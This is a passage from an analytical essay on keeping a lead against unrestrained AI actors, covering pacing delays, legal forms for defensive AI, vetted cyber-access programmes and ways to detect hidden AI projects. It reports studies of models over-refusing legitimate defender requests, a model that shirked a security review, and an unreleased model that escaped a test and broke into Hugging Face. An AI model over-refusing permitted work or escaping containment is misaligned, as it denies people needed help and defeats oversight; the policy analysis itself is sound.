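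Toner's argument starts from the observation that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can track the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop people from getting AI help with making smallpox, it has to restrict every model above a fixed level of ability, which ever smaller computers can reach. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the abilities of the best models.

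The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly compares AI with nuclear weapons. It argues that nuclear controls were costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rival states can match the best models within months.

There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Governments and developers can delay the spread of an ability, for example by keeping the most capable models closed for a while. They can also forecast the ability sooner, because defenders don't need to have a dangerous model before they start preparing for it. If a reliable forecast arrives *W* months before the model, the condition becomes

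*F* + *R* + *U* < *W* + *C*

Encryption can pass the test only because cryptographers understood the danger early. NIST spent ten years on replacements, and no known quantum computer can yet break today's methods. Defenders get no such time to prepare for a discovery that nobody forecast, like the one announced in December.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, in which case *C* is zero. Critical infrastructure may be too hard to overhaul, or several new threats may arrive at once. Toner is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that try to take control themselves.

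Adaptation buffers are most useful against attacks. If the threat is a self-copying probe, defenders can use the buffer only to prepare inspections and other ways to stop a launch.

### What if the restrained side slows down?

The lead exists because the best closed models keep improving. A society in a long reflection might decide to cap that improvement, because building ever more powerful AI could be irreversible. Suppose it stops when it is six months ahead, while its rivals keep improving at the same pace. Its lead falls to four months after two months and to zero after six, and a year after that the rivals are a year ahead.

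Slowing down is better than stopping, but only for a while. If the restrained side progresses at a fraction *r* of its rivals' speed, its lead lasts

*C* / (1 − *r*)

If the restrained systems improve at half the speed of the unrestrained ones, a six-month lead lasts a year. At 90% of their speed, it lasts five years, which is still very short for a period of reflection that might take centuries.

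If a leader stops, its rivals may slow down too if much of their progress comes from copying it. They could still catch up, because the leader has already shown them everything they need to do so, but they would need their own research to overtake it.

A cap does give defenders time if every actor stays below it. They can keep repairing the weaknesses that existing models expose, and even a nine-year migration eventually finishes. The danger comes from anyone who exceeds the cap, because defenders then face abilities they have never been able to study.

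Late in 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, by six weeks. It also promised not to use any new frontier model for research into more capable AI during the first 14 days after training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had announced the delay in a sequel to a September essay calling for slower AI development.

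*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Most of the progress still happens because Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

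The waiting period has more effect if a company applies it to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of almost all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. Their estimate was 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

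A delay of two or three days would hardly slow the defence, using up less than 2% of a six-month lead even if every restrained developer adopted it. A pause long enough to matter for safety would use up far more. Amodei had hoped that pacing would buy an extra year or two, which is longer than any lead in the table. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

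Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends pausing research soon and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails and China keeps pushing ahead, it recommends resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

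Lifland's arithmetic is hard for a restrained majority to avoid. The majority can accept a cap for years only if the cap also binds its rivals, and it then has to find anyone who secretly trains a more capable model. Its lead gives it a few months to do this.

### Can more computing power replace a better model?

Even if the majority lost its lead in quality, it might still have far more computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A small group with an open-weight model has a tiny fraction of either country's share.

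Extra attempts help if a weaker model has some chance of success each time and a cheap test can confirm the result. If each attempt independently finds a flaw with probability *q*, the chance that *n* attempts find it is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, 300 attempts will find it about 95% of the time. At AISI's prices, a defender could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 44 times for the cost of running Opus 4.5 once. If V4-Pro had a 2% chance per attempt at some harder task, at least one of those 44 attempts would succeed about 59% of the time.

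The same formula gives zero when *q* is zero, however many copies the defender runs. Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The test couldn't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Epoch's failed attacks on Chrome may be another sign that spending can't always make up for a weaker model.

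Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement in its searches for flaws in Firefox partly to more capable models and partly to better ways of steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false reports. More computing power is probably most useful for searching widely. Even with a model slightly worse than the attacker's, the restrained majority can check thousands of obscure programs that no human expert would have time to read. It is less likely to find a subtle flaw that only the better model can recognise.

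Extra copies also do little to shorten *U*. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. AI could test an update on a simulated copy of the hospital's network, which would make administrators less afraid to install it, but the hospital would still have to take its scanners out of service for an afternoon to do so.

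## Does restraint make the defenders weaker?

Better models and more chips help the majority only if it can use them. The people and institutions using restrained systems have to obey the law. The systems also refuse some requests that defenders need to make, and the people in charge may hesitate to use force until it is too late. An unscrupulous opponent with an unrestrained model has none of these problems.

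### Five legal forms for a defensive AI

Barten and Martin consider the law a fairly hard limit on defensive AI, because whoever owns such a system is liable for what it does. If a system broke the law anyway, the public would turn against it, and more strongly the more powerful it was. They can imagine a backlash so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to keep acting slightly outside the law.

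What a defensive AI may do therefore depends on whom it works for. Barten and Martin list five possible forms.

| Form | What it may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few legal options outside its clients' own servers |
| Police | Act against people who break the law | Has to wait for a crime, and has to stop at the border |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Normally can't act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
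| Security service | Run secret operations at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Discovery can lead to escalation |
| Sovereign | Take over the functions of a state and do whatever its constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

These forms leave gaps between them. A security company that traces an attack to a stranger's server usually can't break into it, and the police who could seize it may be in another country. An army can operate there, but that country may treat this as an act of war.

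What defenders can do also depends on whether the attacking AI's owner cooperates. If the AI has escaped its owner's control, the owner will probably let defenders shut it down. But a minority actor wants its project to succeed and will refuse, so perhaps only the police can act, and only after the project has broken a law.

A careful actor will put that moment off. Barten and Martin point out that police can't stop someone who gains power without breaking any law, for example by manipulating people. More often, a project might stay legal for most of its length. If *K* is the month in which it first breaks a law, the timing condition for the police becomes

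max(*L*, *K*) + *D* + *A* < *T*

Suppose the police learn of the 24-month project in month 3, but it breaks no law until month 20. If they can't start until then, they need three months to decide and four to act, so they finish in month 27, three months too late. Even if they make every decision in advance, they finish in month 24, at the same time as the project.

The remedy is to make an earlier stage illegal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, bans states from developing or stockpiling chemical weapons, as well as using them. If a licensing rule for large computing clusters made the same project illegal in month 6, the police would finish in month 13. But each such rule also restricts people who aren't running a forbidden project. Barten and Martin warn that broader powers for defensive AI could become a threat themselves, and that legislators would be unlikely to pass them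 unless the public understood the danger.

### When models refuse to help defenders

Someone defending a network may need to ask a model how a piece of malware keeps running after a restart. An attacker could ask the same question, so a model trained to refuse attackers may also refuse the defender.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders. They took 2,390 requests from an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting uselessly vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

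The models refused some of the most urgent work most often. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They never refused to help with reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

Students who said they had permission were refused more often, 21.8% of the time instead of 11.6%. This could be partly because people mention permission when they ask for something risky. But when the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove these statements, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them.

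A person can reword a refused request, but an AI agent working alone may fail. Suppose an agent has to respond to an incident, analyse the malware and harden the system, with one request for each. At the measured refusal rates, and if refusals are independent, it gets all three answers only about 30% of the time.

These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from leading models.

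### Hugging Face turns to an open-weight model

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Its staff then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse.

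The company's staff first sent the logs to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs private. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

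The attacker turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI model. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, it had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had removed its guardrails.

Refusals did not prevent detection in this case, and Hugging Face found another way to do the analysis fairly quickly. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a firm that sells security products, thinks most organisations would have struggled more. Hugging Face's business includes running open-weight models, while an ordinary company might need months just to buy the chips. Cisco Talos suggests that companies could rent private copies of these models, or automatically pass refused requests to a smaller model they control. An industry could also pay for a shared model, though its members would have to agree on the rules and might all need it during the same attack.

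People drew broader conclusions from the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said closed models were dangerous to rely on during an attack, though his business depends on open ones. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, saying that the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

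*Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes a similar experience at another team, which was not under attack. The team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model, so the team switched models.

But many defenders can do a lot with ordinary access. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), security expert Venables said that companies without access to Claude Mythos could still find plenty of vulnerabilities by running GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their code.

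Hugging Face's solution also depended on someone having published a capable open-weight model. If the majority kept such models out of circulation, its defenders would lose this fallback and would have to rely on providers to make exceptions for them.

### Who gets the less restricted models?

The main AI companies now make such exceptions through vetted-access programmes, which give approved defenders models that refuse less often. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each tier completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

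| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here because the model itself had learned to refuse. These are not typical defensive requests, though. One, which only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with, was for a tool, very useful to a thief, that would get past the password store on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies.

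OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, at first to a small group of Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them new. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol
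 produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits. Defenders without access to GPT-6 Cyber therefore lack a considerable advantage, at least until open-weight models match it.

Anthropic, besides running Glasswing, changed its wider programme in October to offer three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions.

| Tier | Main use | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
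|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | No target |

Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, began in September. It has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google first offered a small security model that helps find and repair flaws. According to Shao, it has since begun giving vetted defenders its much larger Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

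These programmes favour organisations that already have security staff. Independent researchers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration. Nobody on the free plan can join. Even the two-day wait for Defense Access is too long for someone who applies during an attack, since Hugging Face finished its whole analysis in hours.

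Restrictions can also exclude people by nationality. In June, the American government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The programmer Armin Ronacher objected that the order covered even foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Smaller defenders can get some of the benefit indirectly. OpenAI lets approved partners run its security models for customers, who get the results without using the models directly. Google has paid for 35 clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. But a town's water company still has to know the help exists and have someone who can act on the advice.

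### Saxe's case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting AI models hurts defenders more than attackers. Serious attackers can train an open-weight model further for hacking, so they have little reason to depend on a closed one whose provider may catch them. A skilled team can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods, so defenders have more to gain from new tools. Defenders also far outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check software before they release it.

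Saxe therefore wants the strongest hacking abilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because he thinks it's riskier if much of the world's infrastructure runs on Chinese ones.

Part of this argument fits the evidence well. According to Lawfare, a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, amounts to an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking AI from malicious actors. Saxe's claim about closed models has less support. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers do use these companies' models, mostly to speed up familiar work such as gathering information and writing malware.

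The earlier example of a program with 100 flaws helps show when Saxe would be right. Suppose the best closed model finds 90% of the flaws and the best open-weight model finds 50%. Attackers without the closed model use the open-weight one. Defenders without the closed model may do the same, but suppose they find only 30% if their employer forbids it or they lack the hardware.

| Who can use the closed model's full abilities | Attackers find | Defenders find | Flaws only attackers know |
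|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and defenders lack the open model too | 50% | 30% | 35 |
| Nobody, but defenders use the open model | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Everyone | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| Defenders only | 50% | 90% | 5 |

Saxe is clearly right that blanket refusals are a poor policy under these assumptions. Giving the model to everyone would reduce the attackers' advantage from 25 or 35 flaws to 9. Giving it only to vetted defenders would be better still, unless they look after less than 80% of the software, in which case access for everyone gives a better average result.

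That comparison assumes that all defenders start using a freely available model as soon as attackers do. If the maintainers of only half the software use it, the attackers' average advantage rises to 27 flaws, compared with 15 if a vetted programme covers the same half. When vetting covers just a fifth of the software, wide access is better only if the maintainers of more than two thirds of all the software adopt the model. The monitoring Saxe wants would improve these figures by catching some attackers.

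The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly defenders would adopt new tools. Saxe expects them to hurry because they are already losing. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, even if defenders gain later. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, found a similar expectation outside computer security. The 43 experts in their workshops, which covered problems such as scams, election interference and violent extremism, mostly expected AI-assisted attacks to outpace existing defences before better ones arrived.

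### Scruples about force

Restrained defenders may also hold back when they could stop a project, as Herd feared responsible people would. Suppose a successful project would do 1,000 times as much harm as a raid on an innocent group. A defender that considered only expected harm would raid any group with more than about a 0.1% chance of being guilty. If all the suspects were just above that threshold, it would raid about a thousand innocent groups for every guilty one.

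Most governments would rightly refuse to do this and would gather more evidence first. The extra months add to the decision time *D*, while an unscrupulous opponent doesn't worry about hitting the wrong target. A defender can recover some of this time by starting with steps that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. An inspection or a temporary hold on a chip delivery needs much weaker evidence than a raid.

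Restraint also has practical benefits. If a defender raided a thousand innocent groups, people would soon stop reporting suspicious neighbours, and some of those groups would start hiding too.

AI providers add limits of their own. In every tier of its programme, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks and damage in the physical world. Under those terms, a government could not use Claude to disable a hidden data centre remotely. It could still send people to seize the hardware. The ban would matter most if the project running there could finish before they arrived, so that only an AI could act fast enough.

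### What lawful defenders have instead

Lawful defenders also have advantages that a hidden actor would have to steal or do without. After Hugging Face found the intruder, it closed the route the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It could do this because it owned the system. It also hired outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, neither of which a criminal can safely do.

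The majority also has more money. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that organisations worldwide would spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly twice as much as the year before. Courts can order a bank or power company to hand over records, and a government can ask a chip maker to stop supplying a suspect. Barten and Martin acknowledge several of these advantages, including staff, public credibility and help from the authorities, but doubt they would be enough against an attacker with a decisive advantage.

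Most of these resources take effect slowly, and many are useful only after a project has been detected. But the restrained majority can prepare some of them in advance. For example, Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Can an exception stay narrow?

Restraint doesn't have to stop an AI from helping to prevent a project. An AI can refuse to design a nerve agent but still help customs officers recognise suspicious orders of its ingredients. An AI that tracks rocket launches doesn't need to know how a probe could copy itself. In hacking, attack and defence overlap much more, because a defender often needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

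Governments have corrected an overly broad rule before, which is a hopeful precedent, though it took years. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states, added software for breaking into computers to its list of controlled goods. Happe and colleagues recount that this also hindered researchers trying to report flaws across borders. After protests between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to apply the rule as written, and negotiators narrowed it to permit harmless security work.

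An exception can also cover too many users. A user's word is poor evidence of good intentions, so providers check identity outside the conversation. Approved users may still misuse their access or lose control of their accounts. Suppose each user has a one-in-1,000 chance of either happening in a year. With 200 organisations of 75 users each, there would be an average of 15 incidents a year. With 20 organisations of 25 users each, the chance of at least one incident a year would still be about 39%.

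The limits inside an exception may also be weak. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes joining an earlier version of Anthropic's programme and finding that its remaining ban on writing ransomware seemed more like a suggestion than a firm control.

The AI itself may also go beyond its task. OpenAI had removed its model's guardrails for a legitimate test, and the model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now encourages Daybreak customers to use a second check that reviews risky actions before the AI takes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newer model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set. This training should help, but a defender would still need to isolate the model in case the training failed.

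For software, a few failures a year may be acceptable in exchange for much better defence, because the provider can suspend an account and maintainers can repair the flaws it exposed. But a single leaked pathogen design or plan for a self-copying probe could allow the project that the restraint exists to prevent. Exceptions for such projects would have to cover finding and stopping them without ever providing the ability to carry them out.

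## What traces does a hidden project leave, and how long have such projects stayed hidden?

A minority actor can run a capable model on a single server. GLM-5.3 takes up 320 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of eight Nvidia H100s, AI chips from 2022 that cost about $30,000 each. The eight chips draw roughly as much power as a home charger for an electric car, and one person can look after them. A state that wants to train a better model in secret may need tens of thousands of chips, as much electricity as a city, and hundreds of staff.

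Most research on finding hidden AI projects deals with large ones, because its purpose is to verify international agreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, and groups them partly by how much access they require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The technical layers mostly work on chips that inspectors can already reach. To find a hidden site, a defender has to follow the chips from the factory, notice the site's physical effects or hear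 about it from someone who knows.

### Chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They conclude that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

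Chips already sold are harder to track. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip but not where it is, as Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

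Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, in breach of American export controls. That is about 3% of the world's stock and enough for six hidden clusters of 100,000 H100s each. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

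Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled chips. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of them. The smallest case involves a student with six chips. Epoch AI's central assumption is that only 25% of smuggled computing power has come to light, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

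Smugglers who sell chips are easier to notice than people who buy them for a private project, because sellers also have to find customers. In 2024, reporters found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. Large orders are also easier to notice than small ones. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia's staff, but nobody inspects every buyer of a single server.

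Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, reported that American authorities had secretly monitored chip shipments to see whether they ended up in China. Buyers in China have learned to search for the tracking devices and remove them, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*.

A more ambitious idea is to build chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive permission. A hidden data centre would then become useless even if nobody found it. Baker and colleagues warn that such locks would have to withstand an owner who can take the hardware apart, and that current chips probably aren't secure enough. The locks also wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use.

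### Electricity and heat

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips use about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A grid operator would notice that, but a state could generate the power itself. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than this. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of power day and night, so high electricity use alone isn't enough to identify an AI project. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as any of the millions of medium-sized businesses.

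The pattern of power use can reveal more than the amount. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines five-minute stretches of a data centre's power record for signs of AI training. It sets an alarm to go off for 1% of stretches without training, and finds that even the best-concealed training runs trigger it several times as often. A single stretch is very weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates. If a concealed run triggers the alarm 3% of the time, it would produce about 9 alarms over the 288 stretches in a day, compared with about 3 at a site without training. After a week, the totals would be about 60 and 20.

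An operator can make the pattern harder to detect, but only by training more slowly or less efficiently. The method is therefore promising for a known data centre whose owner lies about how it is used. It needs a power record from the site, so it doesn't help much with a data centre whose location is unknown.

### Buildings seen from space

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is often the easiest part of a data centre to recognise in a satellite image. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of this equipment with the cost of the chips at $30,000 each.

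| H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of chips | What a satellite image might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | $3 billion | A very large cooling plant and power supply |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | $300 million | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | $30 million | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | $3 million | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

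In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searches satellite images detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They conclude that sites with 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. Their 10 MW limit rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

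Public knowledge is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that its separate database of computing clusters included 10–20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025, but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several layers of verification.

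A project could avoid satellites by building underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically possible. The main difficulty is maintenance, because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repairs. The best time to find the cluster is during construction, because few companies can make the pressure vessels and anyone can follow the ships that lay power cables. It would be much harder to find once it is on the seabed. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that building underground or in disguise costs more and involves more people, any of whom might talk.

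### Materials and money

A laboratory making a pathogen may need hardly any chips, but it needs living samples or synthetic DNA, equipment and a medium to grow the organism in. UN inspectors used Iraq's purchases of such supplies to expose its biological weapons programme in 1995. Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Someone growing a contagious pathogen could use a tiny fraction of that amount, because the pathogen multiplies after release.

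Nuclear inspectors, who know which materials to look for, aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). The paper estimates the remaining risk by multiplying the rate of secret attempts by the chance of missing each one, then adding up the results over time. If states made one attempt every ten years and inspectors missed 10% of them, an average of 0.2 attempts would go undetected in 20 years. That is a good result for arms control, but a poor one for a ban that would end if a single attempt succeeded.

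Large purchases also leave financial records. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing an organisation's cash flow and checking whether its explanations make sense. An AI company that says it spent $1 billion on computing for weather forecasts deserves a closer look. Forging the accounts is possible but requires help from people in finance and at suppliers. But eight chips cost about $240,000, which a small business could spend on vehicles or machinery without anyone asking why.

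### People

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues, who collected these figures, say the lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as electricians, security guards and suppliers' staff.

Some people would know about a secret project without working on it. A specialist in hardware attacks, interviewed by Baker and colleagues, thought the United States had perhaps a handful of very good research groups in the field, and that they all knew one another. If several members of such a small community stop publishing and move to the same city, their colleagues may wonder why. In Shenzhen, a team of former ASML engineers secretly built a prototype of an advanced chip-making machine, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project'*. The machine filled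 nearly a whole factory floor, but Reuters reported on it only after the team had built it and started testing.

Governments can make it easier for whistleblowers to come forward. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI companies regularly send all relevant employees to an office run by the inspectors, for visits of equal length, so that employers can't tell who reported something. Rewards may also help. In 2023, the American financial regulator awarded $600 million to whistleblowers. But a minority actor that has refused to join any agreement won't send its employees to such an office, and may staff its project only with people it trusts completely.

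AI could also replace many of the people who might reveal a project. Baker and colleagues expect some to remain, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. This could work for restrained models, but a minority actor would use an unrestrained one.

### Which traces remain?

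| Trace | A few servers | A large data centre | A laboratory | An industrial or space programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Lost among ordinary sales | Tens of thousands, hard to buy unnoticed | Few or none | Probably many |
| Electricity and heat | Like a home or small office | Clear, but similar to other industry | Like a small business | Very large |
| View from space | None | Cooling plant, power lines, construction | Usually none | Factories, excavation, test sites |
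| Materials | None | Transformers, chillers, cables | DNA, cultures, growth medium | Metals, machine tools, fuel |
| Money | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of millions to billions | Thousands to millions | Billions |
| People | One or two | Hundreds | A few to dozens | Thousands, unless robots replace them |

A space programme eventually leaves an unmistakable trace, because early-warning satellites can detect a large rocket's exhaust soon after launch. That is probably too late to stop a self-copying probe, so the defender has to recognise the factories and engine tests that come first. An actor could move its factories to the Moon or an asteroid, but it would first have to launch a lot of equipment from Earth.

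The traces of AI projects are shrinking. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the computing power chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a job that now needs 130 MW would need less than 10 MW in about five and a half years, too little for satellites to detect reliably. If better software also halved the necessary computing every year, the same drop would take just over two years.

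Spreading the work over many sites makes each site smaller still. In *Import AI 398*, Clark (2025) describes Google DeepMind research that greatly reduces how much data distant sites must exchange while training a model together. He warns that this undermines policies that depend on monitoring large data centres.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s. A cluster that size is about 600 times smaller than the sites a satellite search can reliably find, so the treaty would have to rely mainly on tracking chips and on people who report violations.

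### How long did secret weapons programmes last?

States and groups have hidden much larger projects than a 16-chip cluster, some of them for many years.

| Programme | Began | Size | What revealed it | Hidden for about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | About 1974 | About 30,000 staff at its peak | A defector, 1989 | 15 years |
| Uranium enrichment, Iraq | About 1982 | Thousands of staff | A lost war, a defector and inspectors, 1991 | 9 years |
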